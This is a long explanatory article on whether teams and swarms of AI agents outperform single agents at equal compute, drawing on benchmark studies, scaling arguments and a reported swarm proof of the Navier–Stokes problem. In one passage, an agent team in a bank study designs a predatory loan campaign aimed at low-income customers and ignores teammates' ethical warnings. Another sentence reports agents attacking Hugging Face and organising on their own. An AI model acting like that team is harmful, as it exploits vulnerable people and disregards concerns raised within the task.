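Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in 20% of its attempts, and an automated test recognises a correct fix. If ten agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The agents don't communicate, so the increase from 20% comes entirely from the extra attempts. A matched budget removes this advantage by giving the single agent as much computation as the team.

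A fair test compares a team of ten agents with both a single agent that may work ten times as long and ten separate agents whose best result counts. Beating the single agent shows that the extra computation was better used on more agents than on more time, while beating the separate agents shows that communication helped. Researchers can match model calls, tokens, hours, dollars or actions, but a team that matches on one measure may use much more on another.

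Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans a search and starts several workers, each with its own context window. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its workers and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

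But in Anthropic's data, a team typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times for the agent). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic treats this as an argument for teams, because separate context windows let a system make use of more tokens than one agent can. That is a sound engineering reason to build a team, but it doesn't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens.

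More recent work has the same limitation. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams with four or five workers outscored solo agents on a programming benchmark but made at least twice as many tool calls. Teams whose orchestrator waited for its workers also took about three and a half times as long as solo agents.

### Five layouts on equal terms

Kim and colleagues designed their experiment to remove these differences. They compared a single agent with their four team layouts (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing each model in all five layouts on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations, the number in their January 2026 summary. The latest version adds two benchmarks with eight models each, for a total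 of 260.

Every system used the same prompts and tools and had the same reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per trial. The main experiments used teams of up to four agents, so each member had fewer turns than the single agent. Most benchmarks contributed 50 to 100 tasks per configuration, but the two newer ones contributed only 20, so individual scores on those two are very uncertain.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
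|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | +1.7%, independent | −19.2%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −2.1%, hybrid | −14.9%, independent |
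| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1%, hybrid | −70.0%, independent |

The changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain in finance means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Across all benchmarks and layouts, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

The finance tasks suited teams because the parts of each task hardly depended on one another. For a question about a merger, one worker read the regulatory news, another read the company's filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and ran out of budget before it had covered enough of them.

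In PlanCraft, each step depends on the state left by the previous one. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The first two jobs were pointless, since looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about those jobs, leaving less for the reasoning the puzzle needed.

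Messages between agents use up a fixed token budget quickly. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. If 4,800 tokens had to cover every turn, the single agent would have about 670 for each and the hybrid team about 110. But the teams may have used extra tokens to communicate. Single agents and hybrid teams had similar success rates overall, 46.6% and 45.2%, yet single agents reportedly had about five times as many successes per token, which is impossible if both used equal numbers of tokens. Extra tokens would make the teams' losses look worse and their gains in finance less impressive.

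### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each layout magnified errors. With a single agent set at 1, the factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Workers in an independent team don't check each other's output, so one worker's error goes straight into the combined answer. An orchestrator can notice that two workers disagree or that one has missed a condition in the request. Single agents left out relevant context in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams.

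The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. It doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The independent layout was also weaker than it needed to be, because the program joined the workers' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Its results are therefore little guide to how well separate attempts work when a test chooses the winner, as in the example of the bug.

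Adding more coordination did not always help. Hybrid teams, the most heavily coordinated, had coordination failures such as misread messages or conflicting assignments in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. The orchestrator also may not need to be the most intelligent part of the system. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, in all three model families. But web research is easy to divide, and a weak orchestrator might do much worse at planning an unfamiliar project.

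### When one agent is already good enough

A team has less room to improve on an agent that already succeeds most of the time, but the cost of coordination stays the same. Kim and colleagues estimated where the cost overtakes the benefit by fitting a statistical model to all their results. Leaving out its smaller terms, adding agents changes performance in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will make things worse.

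This threshold made the right prediction for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench, but its position is uncertain. The 0.040 could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. WorkBench is also an exception, since decentralised teams did slightly better there even though single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time.

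A stricter analysis, which accounted for results from the same benchmark being related, weakened the finding further. The single agent's score still reliably predicted a system's performance, but that mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The threshold comes from the interaction between that score and the number of agents, which was no longer statistically significant. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether teams did badly at PlanCraft because single agents were already good at it or because its steps have to happen in order. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

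The full model uses 20 parameters and explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to, or 41% with a better measure of each model's ability as an agent. A much simpler model, using only general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. The full version is more useful for choosing a layout. It picked the best one in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a rule based on model capability alone. But those configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the model, and it predicted scores much less accurately on a benchmark left out entirely.

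### Teams that build on each other's discoveries

Kim and colleagues mostly tested whether dividing a task helps. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), Park, Kontonis and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley tested whether agents can help each other when nobody divides the task. Every agent runs the same model and receives the same goal, with no assigned role and no orchestrator. The agents share a folder with a message log and a list of the best results so far. Each agent has to choose an approach that no other agent has claimed. It may adopt another's method only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it should keep some variation of its own.

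The main tests were the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and two optimisation problems. In one optimisation problem, agents write a program that packs irregular pieces into as small a rectangle as possible. In the other, they build the smallest possible program that reads handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

| Task | Model and team size | Best of the separate agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
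| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6, three agents | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, games solved | Claude Sonnet 4.6, five agents | 2.2% | 8.0% |
| Packing, 3 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.6, three agents | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing, up to 72 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, four agents | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Digit reader, 96 hours | GPT-5.6 Sol, four agents | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |

On ARC-AGI-3, it would take 33 separate agents to match a team of five. Each team member had the same number of game actions as a separate agent, but the teams used nearly twice as many tokens. Communication was still worth the extra tokens, because 33 separate agents would have used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team.

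In the three-hour packing test, Park and colleagues compared 60 single runs with 20 runs by teams of three, so the total agent-hours were equal. In the winning team, the agents improved on each other's work. One agent saw that placing every piece as low as possible left gaps, and proposed choosing positions where a piece touched as many others as it could. Its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of each piece. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls of the box. The result beat the previous best score of 0.894. However, the comparison uses only the best run from each side, so it doesn't show how well teams usually do.

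The digit reader came from a similar relay. It was 1,957 bytes, about a fifth smaller than the best human entry, which no agent working separately beat. In the final stage, an agent whose design had fallen behind combined it with a teammate's and overtook the leading version. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) reports the same pattern in a physics search. Agents that communicated beat isolated ones with the same instructions, quota and tools, partly by recombining each other's findings.

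### The game that only the team finished

The study's most striking result came from LP85, an ARC-AGI-3 game. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent failed to finish it in all 64 attempts, while a team of five finished it in 65% of its 20 runs. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate plausible after 64 failures, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only 21% of the time.

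Park and colleagues also gave one agent as many actions as the whole team, five times the usual number. It peaked at 10% on LP85. On a second game, SB26, the team solved the last level in 15% of runs, five separate agents in about 8%, and the single agent with the larger allowance in none. The extra actions did not make up for the lack of teammates on either game. But the researchers chose these two games because communication had helped on them, so the comparison doesn't show how often it helps.

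When the team of five had to share the actions normally given to one agent, it did worse than that agent on both games, because none of its members could explore far enough to find anything worth sharing. The full-sized teams also started slowly. On ARC-AGI-3, separate agents stayed ahead until each had used around 400,000 output tokens, and on the digit reader the team trailed for about an hour. Kim and colleagues' trials averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but their teams may have stopped long before cooperation could help.

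### Why other equal-budget tests disagree

*Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical analysis, traces a team's success to how much a single agent improves with more computation, how much useful information survives in short messages, and how often the agents fail on the same things. Shared failures can cancel the benefit of extra attempts. If five agents each fail half the time, all five will fail on about 3% of tasks if their failures are unrelated, but on half of tasks if they always fail on the same ones.

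Divisibility affects the first two quantities. *Infrathon* (2026) compared one long run with two or four shorter, separate runs on tasks in speeding up AI software, giving both sides the same number of GPU-hours. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On operators, the small routines that such systems use repeatedly, the best of four short runs did about as well as one long run. Improving a whole system requires an agent to build on its own earlier changes, which are lost when it restarts.

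Even when a team wins, the margin can be small. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team of agents scheduling robots typically searched for about as long as a single agent. The average final loss (lower is better) was about 150 for the team and 156 for the single agent. The team reached the target in all twenty of its runs and the single agent in sixteen of twenty, a difference that could be due to chance.

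Programming is often hard to divide because two people can edit separate files and still break each other's work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, attributes this to poor social skills rather than poor coding. Their training may be partly responsible. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, more capable models were not reliably more cooperative, even when they were instructed to help and lost nothing by doing so.

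Dividing a job among agents can also obscure a requirement that applies to the whole job. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme in which a bank wanted ideas for more profitable loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending. It scored 0.1 for business results and 1.0 for ethics. A team designed a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 and 0.35, so it would look more successful than the single agent if only business results were measured. The team's specialists had concentrated on their own parts, and agents that ignored the ethical question also ignored emails from those that raised it.

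Much of the gap between Park and colleagues' results and more disappointing ones comes from whether agents can check their progress. Every agent can use a game level or a packing score to see whose method is working. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where intermediate results are hard to rank, Park and colleagues' teams of two did no better than two separate attempts. Without a score, agents may follow the first plausible suggestion or compromise between a good answer and a bad one. Infobae reports a study from Emory and Stanford in which teams failed to match their best member even after the researchers told them who the expert was.

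Web research rarely offers such a score. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) found that when agents could read one another's findings throughout a search, about one team in three kept a wrong first candidate as its final answer. The ArcticSwarm system therefore has some agents post their findings without reading anyone else's, then combines the evidence later. With GPT-5, it answered 73.6% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 63.4% for a rival system in a matched configuration. A team without a reliable check can reduce such errors by delaying agreement, though it still has to recognise the right answer at the end.

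A single agent's history can also hurt its performance. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmResearch*, observed that long-running coding agents tend to settle on one approach and then make small edits to it, missing better alternatives. They suspect that this is partly caused by a growing context. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) examined 193 runs by single agents and found that they devoted at most 14% of their output to checking their work, mostly just before stopping. A second agent with a fresh context and instructions to look for mistakes might do better. The same agent might also do better if its scaffold cleared its context and made it check its work earlier.

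The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a direct test of this, in which a single agent generally matched or beat teams given equal computation on text-based reasoning. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, because dividing it helped the agents pick out what mattered. Teams also gained more when built on weaker models, consistent with the direction of Kim and colleagues' threshold. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about teams on similar work. They recommend generating many drafts in parallel and combining them in fewer rounds, which limits coordination overhead.

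But a team doesn't always help a weak model. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, built a planner, an executor and a critic from one small model with seven billion parameters. They used an automatic process to improve the prompts, with the same number of model calls for the team as for a single agent. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks, while the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. Giving the three copies of the model different roles did not lead them to contribute anything different. The process left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed what the executor did.

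Communication seems to help most where individual agents seldom succeed but can recognise progress. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten scored on average 10% higher than the best of ten separate agents across 12 tasks. The gains were largest on tasks that most individual agents failed. One of these involved formalising Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on it, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8.

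### New abilities or better scores?

Most of these results are higher scores on tasks that single agents could already do to some extent. A lone agent can analyse a merger or shrink a digit reader, but less well. Such gains can still matter a great deal, since the 1,957-byte digit reader beat the best human entry and the 3,160-byte one lost to it. For the patchwork theory of AGI, though, the important cases are tasks that a team can do but its strongest member can't, even when given all the team's tools and computation.

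LP85 comes closest. The agents were identical and had the same tools, and a single agent failed even when it was allowed as many actions as the whole team. This result is good evidence that communication can produce an ability that giving one agent more time does not. Understanding AI, a newsletter, calls it an open question whether the result extends beyond a few examples. The study matched the number of actions but not the number of tokens. The single agent also worked with one history that kept growing, so it might have done better with a scaffold that let it start afresh and keep notes.

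The ability was also new only for Sonnet 4.6. Park and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra now succeeds easily on ARC-AGI-3, so on LP85 the team was making up for a weaker model. But on 21 of the 25 games, neither five communicating copies of Sonnet 4.6 nor any copy working alone reached the end. On several of those games, the team got about one level further than the copies working alone.

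## What do hundreds or thousands of agents add?

Most of the controlled comparisons between teams and single agents involved ten agents or fewer. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with about 10,000 agents working at once. The run, often cited as evidence of what swarms can do, is hard to interpret because OpenAI also used a new model and never tried the problem with a smaller team.

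### How the Navier–Stokes run worked

OpenAI's agents proved that a flow that starts out smooth can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which had been an open question. In their proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and shrinking. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, even though its total energy stays finite. The hard part was making enormous terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the outside force stayed smooth.

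OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company started agents on all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others on September 1. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they worked in groups of various sizes whose members could message one another. Researchers gave the groups different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so some tried to prove that flows always stay smooth and others that they can break down.

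The researchers also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can break down too, even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

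They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect each group's most useful findings and added these to new prompts, including prompts for the group that eventually succeeded. ArcticSwarm delays sharing in a similar way.

The proof was complete about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

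While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion output tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each if divided among 10,000 agents. These per-agent averages are rough because the totals may include agents outside the winning group. The average of about 48,000 tokens per message, roughly the length of a short novel, is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the number of agents. It suggests that the agents did a lot of work between messages, producing on average about ten times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues allowed for reasoning in a whole trial.

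OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The internal model has no public price, but Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's rate. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, or $650 per agent.

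People played a significant part in the run. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents. The mathematicians chose the problems, assigned the versions, decided where to concentrate computing power after the Euler result, and arranged for groups to exchange ideas. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own results, so the researchers were mostly managing the work rather than supplying the mathematics. But choosing a promising problem and deciding when to share findings are also part of research, so the run is only weak evidence that a swarm could manage such a project by itself.

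How much OpenAI's system owed to other people's work is also disputed. OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that it later traced to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison, the two had worked for almost a year with extensive help from Claude and Codex. They had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was published, and that the proofs differ significantly. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. Any such help would have come from the model's training, not the number of agents.

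### How much credit does the swarm deserve?

Noam Brown, a researcher who has become the public face of OpenAI's multi-agent work, gives most of the credit to the model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because running thousands of agents costs so much.

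Brown's estimate is worth taking seriously, since one might expect him to play up his own field. But OpenAI also benefits if people think its new model is powerful, and a percentage is a poor way to divide credit between two things if the proof needed both. OpenAI could learn more by removing one at a time, giving the problem to a hundred agents running the new model and to 10,000 running an older one. If the hundred found a proof after a few months, then the other 9,900 mainly saved time. If they never found one, the number of agents mattered a great deal, however good the model was.

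The Euler result is the closest thing to such a test. It took nearly 100 agents 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, while the Navier–Stokes result took up to 880,000 agent-hours, with 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. So a fairly small team of agents running this model could settle a major open question in about two days. This fits Brown's view, but OpenAI had put the Euler problem on its "easier" list, and the Navier–Stokes agents had the Euler solution to build on. Nobody knows whether a hundred agents could have produced the Navier–Stokes result too.

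### Where the gains level off

Anthropic tested teams of different sizes and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document released with the model. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly produced the same result sooner.

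Scores on any test with a maximum must eventually level off. The table extends the calculation for ten agents, each trying to fix a bug separately, to larger groups and harder problems. It shows the chance that at least one agent succeeds if their failures are unrelated.

| Chance that one agent succeeds | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
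| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Ten agents get nearly all the benefit on the easiest of these problems, while on the hardest, most of the benefit comes after the first thousand. Anthropic's results are therefore a poor guide to how many agents a problem like Navier–Stokes needs. Real teams' gains probably level off sooner than the table suggests, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same ways. A small team can also catch up by working longer if each agent can keep making fresh attempts, since 100 agents make as many attempts in ten days as 1,000 make in one.

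Researchers claimed to have found scaling laws for the number of agents before anyone ran swarms of this kind. In *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose with the number of copies. On a set of school maths problems, 15 copies of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did about as well as one copy of the 70-billion-parameter version. Li and colleagues called the copies agents, though in the basic method the copies didn't use tools or communicate with each other.

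Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy of a model independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote of 15 copies is then right 79% of the time, and a vote of 101 copies about 98% of the time. If each copy has only a 40% chance, the figures are 21% and 2%. Extra votes make a model more reliable on questions it usually gets right and less reliable on those it usually gets wrong. The added reliability is useful for a product, but voting does little to extend the range of problems a model can solve.

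In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Qian, Xie and colleagues had agents pass work through a network and improve it along the way. Their system could support more than a thousand agents. They reported a "collaborative scaling law" in which quality followed a logistic curve as the number of agents grew, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off.

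The levelling off has held up better than the idea of a general law. A law based on the number of agents alone can't explain Kim and colleagues' results, which depended heavily on whether the work could be divided.

According to Understanding AI, some OpenAI researchers now call swarms a new scaling law, comparable to the 2024 discovery that models do better when they reason for longer before answering. For thousands of agents, this is still a conjecture, because OpenAI has one very large success and no series of runs at different sizes to compare it with.

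### What speed costs

Economists have a measure for how much faster a job gets done when more people work on it. They call it λ, or the "stepping on toes" parameter, and it works as a parallelisation exponent. If one worker would take a certain time, then n workers take that time divided by

n^λ

Since there are n workers to pay for the shorter time, the total cost, compared with that of one worker, is

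n × (1 / n^λ) = n^(1−λ)

When λ is 1, a hundred workers finish in a hundredth of the time one worker would take, at the same total cost. When λ is 0, they take as long as one worker and cost a hundred times as much.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms running GPT-5.6 Sol. In a post that Understanding AI quotes, he says this is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. If λ is 0.6, 100 agents finish about 16 times as fast as one (100^0.6 ≈ 15.8) and cost about six times as much in total (100^0.4 ≈ 6.3).

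| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 times faster, 3 times the cost | 4 times faster, 2.5 times the cost | 5 times faster, 2 times the cost |
| 100 | 10 times faster, 10 times the cost | 16 times faster, 6 times the cost | 25 times faster, 4 times the cost |
| 10,000 | 100 times faster, 100 times the cost | 251 times faster, 40 times the cost | 631 times faster, 16 times the cost |

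These figures give a rough idea of how much time OpenAI may have saved by using 10,000 agents. If all of them worked for the full 88 hours and λ was 0.6, a team of 1,000 would have needed about two weeks, at 40% of the cost, and one agent would have needed about two and a half years. But Ord's estimate is for an older model, and the calculation assumes that the estimate holds for much larger swarms and that one agent could have found the proof at all.

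The formula becomes less believable as the number of agents grows, because it implies that enough agents could finish any job in a minute. In practice, some steps have to wait for others. Computer engineers account for this with Amdahl's law. If 1% of a job has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly, 100 workers are about 50 times faster than one, 10,000 are only 99 times faster, and no number can be more than 100 times faster.

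Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises a similar problem with standard economic models of research. These models include diminishing returns to adding researchers but leave out limits on how much research effort anyone can use at once. Epoch argues that forecasts also need to consider how quickly technology raises those limits.

Coding swarms have already run into coordination problems in at least one case. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes two swarms from Cursor, a product for writing code with agents. The earlier swarm made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour while building a web browser, and the agent assigned to resolve conflicts created more bottlenecks than it removed. The new swarm made 1,000 commits a second, so Cursor had to replace Git, the standard tool for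 tracking changes to code.

Cursor's new swarm also had problems that human teams never encounter. Two planning agents would unknowingly design the same thing in different places. Planners that knew about each other sometimes blocked one another with competing edits. Cursor had the agents record their decisions in shared documents linked to the code, and had a neutral agent settle conflicts. It then asked the old and new swarms to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from an 835-page manual without seeing the original code. Every version of the new swarm passed the whole test suite, while the old swarm got stuck in its own conflicts.

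Cursor changed too many things at once to show which mattered most, but the result suggests that λ depends on the coordination tools as well as the task. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects agents to need similar arrangements when several edit the same spreadsheet or design file.

Cursor says its swarm gains more from dividing the context among agents than from working in parallel, so speed may not be the main benefit. Planning agents keep track of the goal and write no code, while workers see only their own tasks. This could let a team finish a long project that a single agent would lose track of. In such cases λ is undefined, because it compares the team's time with the time one worker takes to finish, and the single agent does not finish.

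### Do bigger swarms solve harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents works well for solving problems faster but poorly for solving harder ones. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as much input. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as much. Logarithmic returns are worse, since each tenfold increase in input adds a fixed amount of output. With sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

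Suppose that going from one agent to ten adds 10 points to a test score. If returns are logarithmic, each further tenfold increase also adds 10 points, so going to 10,000 agents adds 40 in total. If each further tenfold increase adds half as much as the last, going to 10,000 agents adds just under 19 points, and the total gain never reaches 20, however many agents are added. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to returns that are logarithmic or weaker. He contrasts this with forecasts about AI research, at least one of which relies on the assumption that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. He wants more data than is available, and he accepts that the returns may change.

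Naam's conclusion is compatible with Ord's, because Ord's λ is about the time a job takes, while Naam is interested in how difficult a problem the agents can solve. If each tenfold increase in useful effort raises a score by a fixed amount, a swarm with a λ of 0.6 will show logarithmic gains in its score even while its speed follows a power law.

Test scores are also an awkward measure of difficulty, because the same proportional increase in the length of task a system can handle can add very different amounts to its score. Under the formula METR uses to relate success to task length, with k = 1, a system with a time horizon of one hour scores 9% on a test made up of ten-hour tasks. Horizons of 10, 100 and 1,000 hours bring scores of 50%, 91% and 99%. The first two tenfold increases in horizon each add 41 points, which looks logarithmic, and the third adds only eight, which looks like saturation.

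Nobody has shown that larger swarms multiply time horizons like this, so the example doesn't refute Naam, but it does mean a flattening score is weak evidence for his view. Anthropic's finding that small teams catch up is stronger evidence, at least if they catch up well below the maximum score. If a large swarm could solve harder problems, some gap should remain however long the smaller team works. The best test would use very hard problems that no small team has solved and give the small teams enough time to run out of ideas.

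One reply to Naam is that greater speed can make it practical to do work that a single agent would take too long to finish. If one agent would need two and a half years for a proof, nobody would let it finish, because much better models would come out long before then, but a swarm that needs only four days could complete it. Some results are also useful only if they come quickly, as when a company has to repair a security flaw before attackers find it. Understanding AI applies the argument to AI research, where a swarm's experiments could lead to a more intelligent next model even though they don't improve the agents themselves.

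This reply works only when a single agent would eventually succeed. If every copy of a model makes the same false assumption, 10,000 copies will reach the wrong answer sooner. Naam similarly thinks parallel agents can help search through many possible settings for an AI system but look much less useful for finding new ideas. Navier–Stokes may be a counterexample, since its proof required an unusual construction, which the agents found within days. But if Brown is right that a better model deserves most of the credit, Naam's point about the number of agents still holds.

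The other reply is that models have had little practice working together. Brown says OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, whereas earlier reasoning models learned to think alone and were distracted by messages. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Understanding AI reports that they divided the work and formed teams without being told to. Measurements from older models may therefore underestimate what better-trained swarms can do. If training raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8, a hundred agents would work 40 times as fast as one, instead of 16 times.

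There may be less room for improvement than this suggests. People have spent thousands of years learning to organise themselves, and if Ord is right, they still lose about as much to coordination as GPT-5.6 Sol does. Software agents can share information faster than people, though, and λ may be higher on long tasks where they can check their progress, the kind on which Park and colleagues' teams did best. But better teamwork can't remove steps that have to happen in order, and agents trained to agree may become more prone to groupthink.

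Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, is unsure how much the argument matters while the models are improving so quickly. He may be right if the question is how capable AI will be in two years, but the argument matters much more to anyone who expects the number of agents to make up for what the models lack.

### Coordination as a route beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues see large groups of agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are scaling up AGI systems, discovering a new approach to AI, and having AI improve itself. A collective of agents is a natural candidate because they measure superintelligence against a large group of human experts.

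This case is easier to make than the one for patchwork AGI, because every member of the collective would already be generally intelligent, like the members of a human organisation. But a swarm would need more than equal numbers to outperform such an organisation. With a λ of 0.6, a thousand human-level agents would work about 63 times as fast as one of them, and a thousand people with the same λ would get the same benefit. To do ten times as much as the thousand people, the swarm would need about 46,000 agents, unless its members worked faster than people or coordinated better. OpenAI has already run 10,000 agents at once, so a swarm on that scale is plausible for a company that can pay for the computation. The calculation is much less applicable to a network of narrow agents, because it assumes that any one member could eventually do the work alone.

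## Can long chains of agent work stay accurate?

The Navier–Stokes run ended with a proof that a computer could check in Lean, which would have caught any mistake in the argument. Most long jobs have no such check. A common objection to building AGI from agents is that each step in a job relies on earlier ones, so even a small chance of error at each step can make the final result wrong nearly every time.

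### How errors multiply

The success probabilities of the steps multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring model, so if each step succeeds with probability p, all n succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It also assumes that mistakes are never caught and fixed, which is false of current agents. Codex can call tools hundreds of times for one request. If each request took 300 steps and Codex got each step right 99% of the time, with no recovery from mistakes, it would finish about 5% of requests correctly. An agent that finishes half of them correctly must either make a fatal error on only about one step in 430 or catch and fix most of its mistakes.

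Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and repeats each step until the result passes an automatic check. If the check never rejects good work but misses one error in ten, wrong results get through on about 0.1% of steps.

| Check on each step | All of 100 steps right | All of 1,000 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 90% | 36% |
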